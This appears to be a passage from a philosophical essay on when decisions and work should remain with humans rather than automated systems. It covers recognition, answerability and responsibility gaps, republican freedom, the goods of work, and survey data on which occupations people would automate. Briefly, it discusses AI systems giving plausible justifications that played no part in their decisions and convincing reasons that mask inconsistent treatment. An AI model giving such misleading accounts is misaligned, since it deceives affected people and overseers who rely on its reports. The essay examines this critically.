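But suppose a language model had gone through every page, given the same mark and written perceptive comments. Some of her complaint would disappear, since the mark would now depend on what she wrote. It is much less clear whether the rest would survive. Recognition seems to be partly attention to the particular case, and software can increasingly provide something like that. Susienka's argument depends on the remaining part, which only a person can provide.

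The fourth step of the argument is therefore crucial. Susienka holds that AI systems lack self-consciousness, emotions and the vulnerability that people share, and so cannot recognise anyone. Even if future systems turned out to be conscious, she argues, they would still stand outside the obligations that people have to one another. This seems right about today's society, but it is harder to judge for a society that had given conscious machines both rights and duties.

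Susienka makes several concessions. The loss can be outweighed, and an AI decision may be the best option all things considered, perhaps because the alternative is a long delay. Some people may prefer a machine, for example if courts in their country have long treated people like them unfairly, and Susienka would not stop them from having one. She concludes only that there should be a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and she leaves it to public debate to settle which. (She also thinks that people who hand over such decisions damage their own dignity, which is a separate argument.)

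These concessions make the position more credible but also less useful. A government that wants to automate asylum decisions can agree that something would be lost and then point to a two-year backlog. Susienka does not say how much accuracy or speed would make up for the loss.

### Do doctors belong with judges?

Susienka's inclusion of doctors is mostly compatible with Tasioulas's claim that patients have little reason to care who diagnoses them, if we separate finding out what is wrong with a patient from deciding what to do about it. Tasioulas's example is detecting cancer, while Susienka's medical examples include a treatment plan and a refusal to cover life-saving treatment.

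Tasioulas doesn't think medicine is only about accuracy either. In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, he borrows a contrast from Plato's *Laws* between two kinds of doctor. Slave doctors, who mostly treat other slaves, rush from patient to patient, prescribe by trial and error and explain nothing. A doctor who treats free citizens listens to the patient and his friends, teaches him about his illness and prescribes nothing until he agrees. Tasioulas compares the slave doctor's training to that of a machine-learning system.

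Software may read the scan, but the patient may still be entitled to discuss what to do next with a doctor. An 80-year-old with a slow-growing tumour might reasonably prefer to leave it untreated. That depends on how she wants to spend the next few years, which the scan doesn't show.

Yet in this example the patient makes the decision. The doctor advises her and answers her questions, but she bears most of the weight of deciding. A patient is much more like a defendant if an insurer refuses to pay or a committee gives a scarce liver to someone else. Susienka's argument applies better to medical decisions like these, which other people make about the patient.

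A person can consider someone's case well before the machine acts, as with an implanted defibrillator. The cardiologist discusses the device with his patient and chooses its settings for her, and nobody would accuse him of failing to recognise her if he were asleep when it delivered a shock two years later. But legislators who approve sentencing software have never heard of the burglar it will be used to sentence. It apparently matters that someone has considered the particular person at some stage, but not that anyone is present at the moment of decision.

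### The IBM slide and the responsibility gap

A more familiar slogan for answerability comes from a training slide apparently produced at IBM in 1979, the year Moor published his defence of computer decisions. According to the slide, a computer "can never be held accountable" and so must not make management decisions. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traced what is known of its history. Someone found the page among their father's work papers, and the image seems to have first appeared online in 2017. A flood destroyed the original in 2019, and IBM's archivists could not find another copy.

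The slide's conclusion follows only if we also assume that nobody can answer for the computer. Like a computer, a dog can't be held accountable, but we can hold its owner accountable for what it does.

Goetze, on the Blog of the APA, explains why such a person may be hard to find. On a common view in philosophy, you are responsible for something only if you controlled the actions that caused it and were in a position to know what you were doing. When software refuses a loan without anyone's approval, no employee controlled that refusal. If the software is too complex for anyone to explain, perhaps no one could have known it would refuse this applicant. Dozens of people at the bank and the developer may also have contributed, each so little that it seems unfair to blame any of them for much. The result is a responsibility gap, a machine-produced harm or decision for which nobody can fairly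 be blamed.

These gaps are probably rarer than the argument suggests, because we don't normally require such precise control or knowledge to hold someone responsible. A driver who closes her eyes for ten seconds can't know whom she will hit, but she is responsible because she knew the risk and could have kept her eyes open. Suppose a bank's tests show that 5% of its software's refusals are mistaken. Its managers then know that about 50 of every 1,000 refused applicants have a good complaint, so they can't plead ignorance when one of those applicants comes forward, even if they didn't know which 50 were affected.

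A genuine responsibility gap exists only when everyone took reasonable care and someone still suffered a wrong decision. This also happens without machines. When a careful surgeon's patient dies, for example, we may accept that nobody was to blame. That is harder to accept when a bank refuses someone a mortgage, because the bank has decided not to trust her with its money and she can reasonably expect someone there to defend that decision.

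The worry is greater when a government decides. In *Why not Rule by Algorithms?* (in *Artificial Intelligence*, a journal issue edited by Balogh, Szalai and Zvolenszky, 2019), the philosopher Zsolt Kapelner imagines officials gradually handing over more tasks until algorithms make all political decisions without supervision. He cites an objection from John Danaher, who holds that a government has legitimate authority only if citizens can, at least in principle, find out the reasons for its decisions. Even an algorithm's makers may be unable to explain its decisions. Citizens could then reasonably suspect that it relied on reasons they would reject, and they would have no way to check.

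### Why the vacuum leaves no gap

A robot vacuum seems at first to create responsibility gaps routinely. Nobody controls whether it cleans the hall before the kitchen, and nobody could have predicted this exactly, so nobody is responsible for it under Goetze's two conditions.

| | Robot vacuum | Loan software |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the particular choice? | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who could have predicted it? | Nobody exactly | Nobody exactly |
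| Who loses if it is wrong? | Usually the owner | Usually the applicant |
| Who can demand an answer? | Usually nobody | The applicant |

The vacuum and the loan software differ only in the last two rows of the table. A responsibility gap is troubling when someone has a complaint and nobody to take it to. If the vacuum misses crumbs on its owner's floor, she has no complaint against anyone, except perhaps the shop that sold it.

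If the robot knocks over a guest's antique vase, the guest can complain to the owner, who should apologise and offer to pay because she invited the guest and left the robot running. If a fault in the machine caused the damage, the owner can complain to the manufacturer. The households whose cameras a stranger could access also had an obvious company to complain to. These cases show that whether people have someone to hold answerable depends more on whether somebody has accepted responsibility for the machine than on how independently it acts.

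### Answering for a machine

This suggests replying to the IBM slide that the people who deploy a machine can answer for what it does. In the 1990s, the computer ethicist Helen Nissenbaum proposed holding software developers strictly liable. They would have to pay for the harm their products cause even if they had done nothing wrong, as makers of hazardous materials may have to.

Goetze thinks that rules of this kind are only part of the solution, because they let us punish someone but don't make anyone act responsibly. He compares developers and banks to parents. When a child breaks a neighbour's window, we expect the parents to apologise, explain and help put things right, even though they didn't control the throw and may not have foreseen it. Likewise, the people who build and use lending software should explain its refusals and apologise for its mistakes, and if nobody can explain how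 it decides, they should replace it.

Alrawashdeh's short essay *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* (2023) argues that responsibility can often be traced to whoever made the rules. In its example, an emergency department nurse follows the guidelines and puts a young woman with chest pain low in the queue, because patients of her age and sex rarely have heart trouble. The woman has a heart attack while waiting. If the guidelines were flawed, the people who wrote them are responsible, not the nurse. Alrawashdeh calls the guideline writers' decisions original and the nurse's derivative. Alrawashdeh would let computers make only decisions that trace back to a person willing to take responsibility for them.

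Alrawashdeh counts judges' decisions as derivative, since judges apply laws that others have made. Her argument therefore seems to allow a computer to sentence burglars as long as legislators agree to answer for the sentences, a surprising result for an argument about the importance of responsibility. Judging is also less like the nurse's job than this classification suggests. When the law permits anything from 18 to 30 months, legislators have left part of the decision to the judge, and they can't fully answer for a choice they didn't make. Alrawashdeh does accept that many decisions mix the two kinds.

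Tasioulas agrees that people remain responsible for the systems they design and adopt, but he thinks this responsibility is different in kind from a judge's. A judge has committed herself to following the law and to her decision as a correct application of it, so she can answer for it to the person in front of her. Tasioulas thinks this has value in itself, which is why someone who loses a case, and even thinks the judge was wrong, may still be glad to have had a day in court. By contrast, a minister who approves sentencing software answers from a distance, and to everyone sentenced with it at once.

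The difference is real, but a well-run organisation could reduce it. A bank could assign every automated refusal to a named employee who must explain it on request and has the power to reverse it. She would then answer for a particular refusal about as directly as most loan officers do. (Without that power, she would only be there to absorb the blame.) When an organisation does this, applicants have little reason to object to the software on grounds of answerability.

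But it does not give her recognition, because nobody considered her before the refusal took effect, and nobody will unless she complains. Britain's new safeguards mainly provide answerability, since they apply after a decision is made. The British regulator's test for meaningful involvement comes closer to providing recognition.

### When the office is already impersonal

Defenders of automation can also question how much recognition people get now. A clerk who stops someone's benefit because the rules leave no choice does not bear the moral weight of the decision. Sparks and Jayaram (2022) observe in *Rule by Automation* that you can complain about such a decision, but once you realise that the official had no discretion, you have nobody to blame. The claimant gains very little from having dealt with a human being. Judges who have to get through 40 cases in a day may not give people much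 more recognition.

Tasioulas anticipates the accusation that he compares real machines with ideal judges. He answers that a proper explanation and a real exchange between citizens are at least possible with a human judge, and that people can reasonably hope for them there, while it is pointless to hope for them from a machine.

This answer has some force, but it depends on how likely the hope is to come true. If one official in a hundred listens, the other 99 claimants get nothing in return for any extra mistakes officials make. But bad treatment by officials doesn't show that good treatment is worthless. Patients at a hospital with rude nurses still have a claim to courtesy, and the hospital has a reason to train its nurses better.

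What people lose through automation therefore depends on what they had before. An applicant loses neither recognition nor answerability when software replaces a clerk who read a number off a screen and had no power to change the result, because she had neither to begin with. In that case, the comparison with bureaucracy fully answers the objection to automation. But a burglar loses both when software replaces a judge who could listen to him, change her mind and explain why, and the fact that other offices are just as impersonal does not make up for that loss.

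One risk of this reasoning is that an agency could first take away its staff's discretion, perhaps to save money or make decisions more consistent, and then argue that replacing the staff with a machine would deprive claimants of nothing more. Each step might look harmless, but together they would leave claimants with no one who could listen to them.

### Reasons without a person

Perhaps what people really need is a good reason for the decision, whoever or whatever provides it. Tasioulas doubts that machines can provide the right kind. He raises four problems:

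- There may be no explanation of how the system reached its decision, or the company may keep it secret.
- The explanation may be too technical for the person to understand.
- It may not justify the decision. In one experiment, software that told wolves from huskies turned out to rely on snow in the picture.
- The system may produce a sound justification that played no part in its decision. Tasioulas calls this "fool's gold".

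A defender of automation can reply that the first three problems come from asking for transparency when we should ask for justifiability. A system is transparent if we can see how it reached its decision, and justifiable if we can understand why the decision is correct. Suppose a welfare agency's software flags a woman for an overpayment because she has changed her phone number twice, a pattern common among people who fail to report a new job. From a transparent system, she would learn about the phone numbers, which would baffle her and would not show whether she owed anything. From a justifiable system, she would learn that an employer had reported paying her €900 in March, when she had declared no income. She could check that against her payslips, and it would help her even if the software had never used it.

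The reply is persuasive for someone who wants to know whether to pay or appeal. Learning exactly how the software works might satisfy her curiosity, but a specific claim about her wages lets her show that the agency has made a mistake. Such a claim also helps an official who is deciding whether to follow the software's recommendation, since he can check the reasons offered for flaws.

But a system that writes convincing reasons can also hide bad decisions. It might cut one claimant's benefit because she missed three appointments, yet find another's record acceptable although he missed four. Each claimant could find their own letter reasonable. Only someone who compared many letters would discover that the agency was treating one group more harshly. Justifiability therefore requires regular checks that the reasons are consistent, which the person affected can't carry out herself.

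Tasioulas's remaining problem is that the stated reasons may have played no part in the decision. This also happens with human judges, as the war crimes experiment showed. Still, it matters to people who plan their lives around decisions, because such reasons are a poor guide to how future cases will be decided. A trader who studies a court's rulings to find out what the law allows will learn nothing useful if the court's software decided on other grounds and may do so again.

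With those safeguards, good reasons can supply much of what people want from answerability, since they make it possible to contest a decision. They do less for recognition. Giving a person reasons does treat her as someone who can understand and dispute them, but the student who gets a perceptive machine-written report on her thesis may still wish that somebody had read it. The letter of condolence is the clearest case. A widow wants to know that someone was thinking about her husband, not to be given a justification, and a machine can't meet that wish by writing well.

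### Freedom from an official's will

The replies so far treat a human decision as something the person affected would like to have, if it weren't too burdensome. Sparks and Jayaram argue that the person may have reason to want to escape it. They draw on republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy. Philip Pettit and others in this tradition define freedom as the absence of domination. One person dominates another if he has the power to interfere in her choices at will, even if he never uses it. The standard example is a slave whose kind master leaves her alone for her whole life. She is still unfree, because being left alone depends on his good mood.

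Officials with discretion have a little of the same power. A police officer who may search anyone he "reasonably" suspects can choose whom to stop, within limits, so an innocent passer-by has reason to be polite. Pettit thinks such power is acceptable if citizens control the laws behind it and can contest its use. Sparks and Jayaram require more, because the passer-by still depends on the officer's will when the officer decides whom to stop.

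A machine has no will for anyone to depend on. A claimant doesn't have to sound grateful to it or worry that it will dislike her. Pettit's test of freedom is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. A claimant may find it easier to look her caseworker in the eye if she no longer has to please him.

Sparks and Jayaram require that elected representatives, or people they appoint, introduce the system, that citizens be able to contest its decisions, and that it rely only on factors everyone can accept as relevant. A bank's lending algorithm would fail these conditions if nobody elected the bankers, customers couldn't contest its refusals, and it served only the bank's interests. Such software simply carries out the bankers' will. So the argument may support automating welfare payments and even sentencing, but it doesn't support automating loan refusals at such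 a bank.

Kapelner thinks Danaher's objection fails because algorithms have no will of their own. The demand for public reasons arises when some people rule over others, and here nobody would be ruling. But he denies that this makes citizens free. He imagines that a scientist puts a chip in his brain to make every decision about his career at random, then never interferes again. Nobody else's will has replaced Kapelner's, but he is clearly less free, because his own will no longer counts. Citizens would be in a similar position if algorithms settled all political questions, however wisely.

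This objection is strong against handing over government as a whole, but weaker against automating particular decisions under laws that citizens can still change. Someone whose pension a computer calculates can vote for a party that promises a different formula, whereas the man with the chip cannot influence his career at all.

Sparks and Jayaram also have doubts about their own argument. They expect that almost anyone who imagines being sentenced to prison by a machine will feel deeply uneasy, even if the sentence is just. One possible explanation is that a human judge could have been in the defendant's place. They aren't convinced, because judges are seldom defendants themselves and the mere possibility isn't enough. If a society chose its rulers for life by drawing lots among children, any citizen could have been a ruler, but the society would hardly be a democracy.

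Sparks and Jayaram prefer the explanation that a defendant can judge the judge in return. He can resent or blame her, and she can usually be hurt by this, so the vulnerability is partly mutual. They compare a relationship without this vulnerability to a marriage in which the partners share every decision fairly but neither cares how the other feels about it, and something essential is missing. A defendant sentenced by a machine can say that the sentence is wrong, but resenting the software would be pointless. He could resent its designer, but she may honestly reply that she never foresaw his case. Sparks and Jayaram are not sure how much this matters, because a society is different from a marriage.

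Of the replies, the republican argument is the most direct challenge to the demand for recognition. An official who is free to see a claimant as an equal is also free to look down on her. Susienka acknowledges the same problem in the concession about people who have suffered biased treatment. A man whom caseworkers have despised for years may not feel respected when he is offered another caseworker.

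Letting people choose is a sensible way to accommodate both sides. If recognition is owed to the person affected, she can usually decline it, as she can decline an apology. A welfare agency could offer each claimant a decision by software or by an official, with reasons and an appeal in either case. Claimants might choose the official if their circumstances were unusual, or the software if they were tired of explaining them. For the choice to be real, those who wanted an official must not have to wait six months for one.

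Sentencing is harder to arrange this way. If the software were more lenient than the judges, offenders would choose it for that reason, and two burglars who had committed the same crime would serve different terms. Susienka points out that judges also owe justice and respect to victims. An offender who prefers a machine can give up his own claim to a human judge, but not the claim of the family whose home he broke into.

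## The view that some tasks are worth doing ourselves

A widow may feel cheated if she learns that a machine wrote her letter of condolence. The friend who sent it has also missed out, because writing it himself would have required him to spend half an hour remembering her husband.

The fifth answer is that leaving people out of a task is objectionable when doing it has value for the person who does it or for a community, even if a machine would do it just as well. On this view, automating vacuuming is acceptable because most people find it a chore. In the Munich test, people who pushed the vacuum themselves were slightly more satisfied with the floor, but hardly anyone would give up a robot for that.

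### What people get from doing a task

In *The goods of work (other than money!)*, Gheaus and Herzog describe four things people can get from work besides an income. These are excellence, which covers both developing a skill and what someone accomplishes with it; contributing to society; belonging to a community of rough equals who do things together; and winning recognition. A job can provide some of these without the rest. For example, a lonely gravedigger contributes to society but has no community at work, and a cheerful team may make ornaments that nobody needs.

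Money can't buy these goods, and most people have to work such long hours that they have little time to find them elsewhere. Gheaus and Herzog therefore think that a labour market can be unjust even if it pays everyone enough.

Achievement is close to what they call excellence. *Automation, work and the achievement gap* (Danaher and Nyholm, 2020) begins with Lee Sedol, who won 18 world titles at the board game Go. He lost 4–1 to DeepMind's program AlphaGo in 2016 and retired in 2019 because even the best human player was no longer at the top. Danaher and Nyholm think an achievement is generally greater if the result is valuable and if the person brought it about through their own actions rather than luck, put in effort or years of dedication, and chose to do it.

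Automation can weaken the first three of these even for people who keep their jobs. A warehouse worker who follows a route chosen by an algorithm no longer plans anything. A technician who repairs the machines is indispensable but, like a band's road crew, doesn't do the main work. People who direct the machines keep more of the credit, but few workers get such jobs. Danaher and Nyholm call the result an achievement gap, the reverse of a responsibility gap, because something good has happened and nobody deserves much praise for it.

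Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, points out that this could mean two things. The weak claim is that automation may open such gaps, which Sedol's case makes hard to deny. The strong claim is that automation may reduce people's chances of achievement overall. To support the strong claim, we would have to count the achievements that automation makes possible as well as those it takes away. Chess, for example, has flourished since a computer beat the world champion in 1997, presumably because players care how they compare with other people.

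Tasioulas offers a more general reason to value doing things ourselves. He thinks a good life consists largely of engaging successfully in worthwhile pursuits, so nobody can give it to us. If a government put a happiness drug in the water supply, everyone might feel content, but they would not have done anything. Similarly, a helicopter can take someone to the top of a mountain, but that doesn't help her if she wanted to climb it.

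### Jobs that nobody is supposed to want

In *The Future Is Rosie?*, Riek and Irani (2025) deny that machines can always take over drudgery, which may seem to follow if the value of doing a task is what counts. Riek is a roboticist and Irani studies technology and labour, both at the University of California, San Diego. They reject five arguments they often hear from engineers, the first of which is that nobody wants the jobs in question.

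Roboticists describe some jobs as dirty, dangerous and dull. Riek and Irani accept that robots are well suited to clearing mines and toxic waste, but they think many other jobs are unpleasant mainly because of how employers organise them. Looking after old people can be safe and rewarding for someone with enough time, proper equipment and decent pay. A dull job can become more interesting if workers set their own pace or mix it with other tasks. Social scientists have found that refuse collectors, gravediggers and oil rig workers usually see themselves positively. Riek and Irani conclude that the people who do a job are the best judges of whether it should disappear.

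They answer the other four arguments as follows:

- Employers often say they need robots because of a labour shortage. Riek and Irani reply that the usual causes are low pay, heavy workloads and the cost of childcare, which robots don't fix.
- Engineers say they want to help workers, not replace them. At the bank JPMorgan Chase and the fragrance company Symrise, staff worked with AI tools that were supposed to help them. After a year they had unwittingly trained the tools to do key parts of their jobs.
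- Automation is supposed to create new and better jobs. Riek and Irani cite research suggesting that it has displaced more work than it has created for the last 30 years, and many of the new jobs consist of minding machines, such as rescuing shoppers at self-checkouts.
- Machines are supposed to give everyone more leisure. Washing machines and other appliances did not reduce the time American women spent on housework as industry spread, because standards of cleanliness rose.

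Riek and Irani openly take the workers' side, and they borrow their format from union organisers, who prepare people for arguments they are likely to hear. Their evidence shows that the promised benefits don't come automatically, but it doesn't show that they never come. Washing machines did at least give families cleaner clothes, and a robot vacuum has the advantage that nobody has to load it.

Their first reply matters most here because it shows that "drudgery may always be automated" is too simple. Whether a task is drudgery depends partly on the conditions. Vacuuming one's own hall for ten minutes is very different from vacuuming 15 hotel rooms on a tight schedule, and the hotel could improve the job by allowing more time. Even so, many hotel cleaners might prefer a robot to do the vacuuming if their wages stayed the same.

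### A cleaner with fewer hours

Workers' pay often changes when a machine takes over part of their job. In a hypothetical example, a cleaner works four hours a week in each of six homes at €15 an hour, and spends one of the four hours vacuuming. Every household buys a robot vacuum for €500 and cuts her time to three hours. She loses €90 a week, a quarter of her income. Each household saves €15 a week, so its robot pays for itself in about eight months.

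The same machine would be a relief to a householder who does her own vacuuming after a day at work. It could be a relief to the cleaner too, if the households shared the savings. If they gave her half, she would receive €45 a week for six hours she no longer worked, and they would keep the other half. But they have little reason to offer this, and she can do little to make them. Most of her complaint is therefore about who gets the savings, and she could make the same complaint if the households had bought carpets that needed less cleaning.

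A household doesn't seem to wrong its cleaner merely by needing less help, provided it gives fair notice. A single household also couldn't do much about a general fall in demand for cleaners. Governments are better placed to help, for example by taxing some of the gains from automation to pay for unemployment benefits and training.

Money may not make up for everything people lose when they lose their work. The philosopher Michael Sandel distinguishes the fair sharing of income from "contributive justice", which Noema's *The Quest For Contributive Justice* describes as positive recognition of a person's contribution and role in society. He thinks much popular anger comes from seeing both money and prestige go to people who manage money rather than to those who produce valuable goods. *Good Work* argues that many people want to spend part of their lives doing good for others, and that a job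 that lets them do so may be a good in life if it isn't otherwise bad. A cleaner who likes knowing that an elderly man relies on her to look after his flat would lose something if she were replaced, even if she kept her full pay.

Tasioulas thinks that a basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, would hardly make up for the large-scale loss of jobs unless art, friendship, play or religion could replace what people got from working. He would rather use AI to make jobs more fulfilling. Gheaus and Herzog are more hopeful, because they think a basic income would let people afford to look for the goods of work elsewhere, which would greatly weaken the case for spreading those goods fairly among jobs. Many retired people find them in choirs, on allotments or in looking after grandchildren, though most of them also have a working life to look back on.

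### If machines did everything better

Both proposals would face a harder test if machines did every useful task better than people. There might still be paid work, because leaving people idle would be wasteful. Suppose that in an hour a machine can clean ten rooms or write 100 reports, while a person can clean one room or write one report. Each room the machine cleans means ten fewer reports, but each room the person cleans means only one fewer, so it is more efficient for the machine to write and the person to clean.

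This reasoning, which economists call comparative advantage, guarantees neither a decent wage nor a decent job. If an hour of machine time costs €1, the machine can clean a room for ten cents, so nobody who wants only a clean room will pay a person more than that. People who hoped machines would take over the drudgery may also be dismayed that the efficient division of work leaves the cleaning to humans.

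Some customers would pay more for a person to do the work, as with hand-made furniture or a chess tournament. Those tastes might fade, especially if the machines' work became much better. Moral reasons for keeping people involved might seem more durable, since they don't depend on what customers like.

Even if better results can outweigh a moral reason for doing a task ourselves, a better machine won't necessarily outweigh it, because some results can only improve so far. If judges already pass a fair sentence in 95 cases out of 100, even a perfect machine can improve only the other five. A reason to keep human judges could be strong enough to justify five unfair sentences but not 50, although the five offenders may well disagree. Such a reason is less likely to prevail where machines could bring much larger gains, as in finding cures for diseases.

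Some goods of doing would survive better than others in such a world. People could still develop skills and enjoy one another's company, as chess players do. Contribution would be harder to preserve. A volunteer who serves soup more slowly than the machine beside her isn't helping hungry people get fed. If they are also lonely and want to talk to her, she may still contribute by keeping them company.

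### A right to be free from automation

*Automation Anxiety And a Right to Freedom from Automated Systems and AI* (Bhorat, 2023) proposes a general legal right to resist automation, which would protect people's ability to work, to know where the things they read and watch come from, and to make their own decisions. An earlier essay, *The Right To Be Free From Automation*, calls the right "qualified". Firms could still automate, but the law would require them, or at least give them an incentive, to first try every way of saving the affected jobs and wages. People could also opt out of automated decisions and use a human alternative.

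Bhorat's main example is Pick n Pay, a South African supermarket chain that tried self-checkouts in 2016, when unemployment was high and unions were powerful. The country's largest union federation threatened a boycott, and the company soon dropped the trial. Bhorat doubts that South Africans missed much, since self-checkouts bring new kinds of theft and make customers do the cashier's work. But the unions got this result through bargaining power, so a legal right would matter most to workers who have no union.

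The three parts of the proposed right have less in common than its name suggests. The part about knowing where a picture came from is meant to prevent deception, which a label can do even if machines keep making pictures. The part about work mostly concerns bargaining power and how gains are shared.

The part about decisions combines two different cases. If an app chooses a woman's career for her, it may weaken her own ability to choose. But a loan applicant never had the power to approve her own loan, so software that refuses it takes the decision away from a loan officer, not from her. She may still be owed a human decision, but that is the argument of the fourth answer and has nothing to do with the value of deciding for oneself.

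Bhorat is more persuasive about skills. Pilots who rely on automation can get out of practice at the mental tasks of flying by hand, and doctors who depend too heavily on software may get worse at diagnosis. Passengers and patients need those skills when the equipment fails. That is a good reason to make pilots practise, whether or not they enjoy it, and even people who care only about results can accept it.

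### Leaving the choice open

People disagree about which tasks are worth doing ourselves. One man bakes bread every Sunday and would hate to have a machine do it, while his neighbour never wants to bake again. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people should be free to act on their opinions as long as they do so at their own risk. A liberal can therefore reply that the value of doing a task ourselves is a reason to let people choose, but seldom a reason to forbid machines from doing it.

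The philosopher Richard Arneson once went further and objected that a right to meaningful work would favour people who want satisfying jobs over people who want other things from life, though he has since changed his mind. Gheaus and Herzog point out that an unregulated market isn't neutral either, because it suits people who mainly want money from their jobs. They also doubt that workers can simply accept less pay for a more satisfying job. The worst-paid jobs are often the least satisfying, and someone with a family and a mortgage can't easily leave one.

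The liberal reply therefore suits the householder better than her cleaner, because the householder can choose whether to vacuum, while the cleaner's work depends on what her customers choose. Options can also disappear without anyone forbidding them. If most customers bank online, the bank may close its local branch, and the few who liked dealing with a cashier no longer can. Bhorat's demand for human alternatives makes sense here, at least for essential services, though customers who are happy with the app would pay part of the cost.

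### The habit of deciding

Some activities are valuable only if many people take part, so leaving each person to choose may not be enough to protect these activities. Susienka thinks taking responsibility for ourselves and our society is one of them. Susienka's first argument against handing over weighty decisions was about the recognition respect owed to the person affected. The second is that people who hand them over lose the habit of taking this responsibility, which damages their own dignity.

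Susienka thinks that applying laws to particular people keeps people asking whether the laws are good. Suppose the law requires a five-year sentence for a certain drug offence. A judge who has to impose it on one addict after another may start to wonder whether the law is right, and may eventually question it in public. Software could impose the same sentences without anyone having to consider whether the law is right.

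Susienka also draws on the American philosopher John Dewey, who thought that democracy breaks down when people feel shut out and lose their sense of "effective responsibility". If software worked out our interests from our data and acted on them for us, we might stop seeing ourselves as people who can shape society.

Susienka gives no direct evidence for this prediction about how people would change. If it came true in sentencing, judges would lose the habit, but few other people would change, since most citizens never sentence anyone. Journalists could still report the software's sentences, and voters could still object to them.

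The prediction is more worrying for decisions that ordinary citizens share in. Tasioulas thinks taking part in government matters partly because it affirms people's status as free and equal members of the community, in addition to any improvement it brings to the decisions. He also thinks people who reason and cooperate at work are better prepared to do so in politics. But in a 2021 poll that both philosophers mention, about half of Europeans favoured replacing at least some members of parliament with AI.

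### Juries and votes

Many people regard jury service as a nuisance, and under the liberal reply each of them could let a machine serve instead. But a jury is supposed to be a cross-section of the public, and one made up of machines and the few people who wanted to serve would not be. The defendant and everyone else who lives under the law have an interest in who serves.

Jurors can also acquit someone who has clearly broken a law they consider unjust. In the 1850s, some juries in the northern United States refused to convict people who had helped slaves escape. Southern juries later used the same power to acquit white men who had killed black people, so it does not guarantee justice, but it does give ordinary people a direct say in how the state treats their neighbours. If everyone could hand that say to a machine to avoid a week of service, the public might lose it without ever deciding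 to give it up, which is a reason to require people to serve rather than merely allow them to.

Voting is different because most democracies let people abstain. But they don't let people sell their votes, so being free not to vote doesn't mean being free to do anything with a vote. Suppose an app used a woman's messages and purchases to predict perfectly how she would vote, then cast her vote for her. The count would be the same as if she had voted herself. If she may abstain, why shouldn't she use the app?

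One reason is that she may have no settled choice until she has argued with her brother, listened to the candidates and thought it over. Dewey wrote that democracy requires everyone to take part in the "formation of the values" that regulate their life together. An app can report values people have already formed. If everyone relied on it, they would have much less reason to listen to one another, and the app would eventually be predicting opinions nobody had formed. Abstaining doesn't have this effect, because it leaves the choice to other citizens who have thought about it, or at least could have.

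## What people accept, and what their acceptance shows

Defenders of all five views appeal to reactions they expect most people to share, such as a widow's disappointment on learning that a machine wrote her letter of condolence. Researchers have asked thousands of people which tasks they would leave to machines, and why. The answers help show which of the five views people already hold. Because attitudes to machines change (passengers once walked out of lifts that had no operator), it is harder to say whether those people are right.

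### Which jobs Americans would hand over

For *Performance or Principle* (2025), Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School surveyed 2,357 US adults about 940 occupations. According to *Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026), each participant read standard descriptions of ten randomly chosen occupations and said whether AI should take over the core tasks, given what it can do now. Participants then answered again while imagining that AI did those tasks better than people and at a much lower cost.

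The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* found majority support for automating 30% of the occupations it covered with current AI, and 58% with better and cheaper AI.

Friis and Riley also wanted to find the jobs that people would keep from machines however well the machines performed. They had participants rate their agreement with seven statements about each job, such as "No matter how advanced AI becomes, this job should remain off-limits to machines". Another statement was about feeling betrayed on finding out that AI was doing the job. The average answer, from 1 to 7, gave each job a score for moral repugnance. Friis and Riley called a job repugnant to automate only if the whole 95% confidence interval around its score lay above the midpoint of 4. About 12% of the occupations met that standard. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?*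 (2026) lists scores from both ends of the scale:

| Off limits | Score | Open to automation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | File clerks | 2.17 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges and hearing officers | 5.62 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Athletes | 5.52 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |

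Roughly 30% of occupations fall in between, with neither majority support for automation nor a clearly repugnant score. SUFE's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), a reposted Harvard article, mentions bakers and nuclear reactor operators among the jobs for which better technology was not enough to persuade people. Each occupation received only about 25 ratings, so the confidence intervals are wide, and a larger survey would probably have moved some of these jobs into one of the other two groups.

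### A same-result test by questionnaire

The second question works much like the same-result test. Someone who opposes automated filing only because software loses documents should stop objecting when asked to imagine software that loses fewer than a clerk does. If she still objects, she must care about something other than how well the filing goes.

Friis and Riley conclude that most resistance to automation is about performance and will fade as AI improves. Their figures also allow a more cautious conclusion. At first, 70% of occupations lacked majority support for automation, and about three in five of those still lacked it when people were promised a better and cheaper machine.

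People may not have objected on principle in all the remaining cases. The same-result test fixes everything that happens to everyone, whereas Friis and Riley fixed only the quality of the core tasks and the cost. A participant could still have opposed automated bakeries because bakers would lose their jobs. Others may not have believed what they were told to imagine, which seems especially likely for nuclear reactors. The question can also miss objections, because a participant who thought something would be lost might still have said yes to a machine that was better and cheaper.

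With those reservations, the table counts against two of the five views. If acceptance depended on the stakes, people would worry more about automating the work of transportation planners, whose mistakes can kill, than that of athletes. The judgment view fits little better, since planners and marketing strategists constantly weigh considerations that no rule settles. The results view fits the largest group of jobs but cannot explain the 12%.

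The view that a person is owed another person's attention fits that group best. A priest, a therapist, a childcare worker and a hearing officer all deal with a particular person. Athletes and artists, also in the group, fit the fifth view better, because people don't watch a race only to see something finish quickly.

Asking about whole occupations is a crude way to measure what people accept. Childcare workers both comfort children and wipe tables, but participants had to accept or reject automation of the core tasks together. They were also not asked about their own jobs, and Riley warns in the reposted article that people may be less relaxed once automation affects them. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) reports a survey that asked American workers about their own tasks. The workers favoured automating 46.1% of these tasks, even after considering job loss and reduced enjoyment. That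 share is surprisingly high, but it is easier to give up a tedious task than a whole job.

### What makes a use of AI acceptable

Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, asked about particular uses instead of whole occupations. They had 589 US adults each rate 12 uses from a list of 100, on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Letting AI determine criminal sentences without human review scored 1.85. Deciding asylum cases scored 2.42, judging small claims 2.64 and hiring without human review 2.73. Using AI to determine eligibility for government benefits scored 3.59, much closer to the neutral point of 4.

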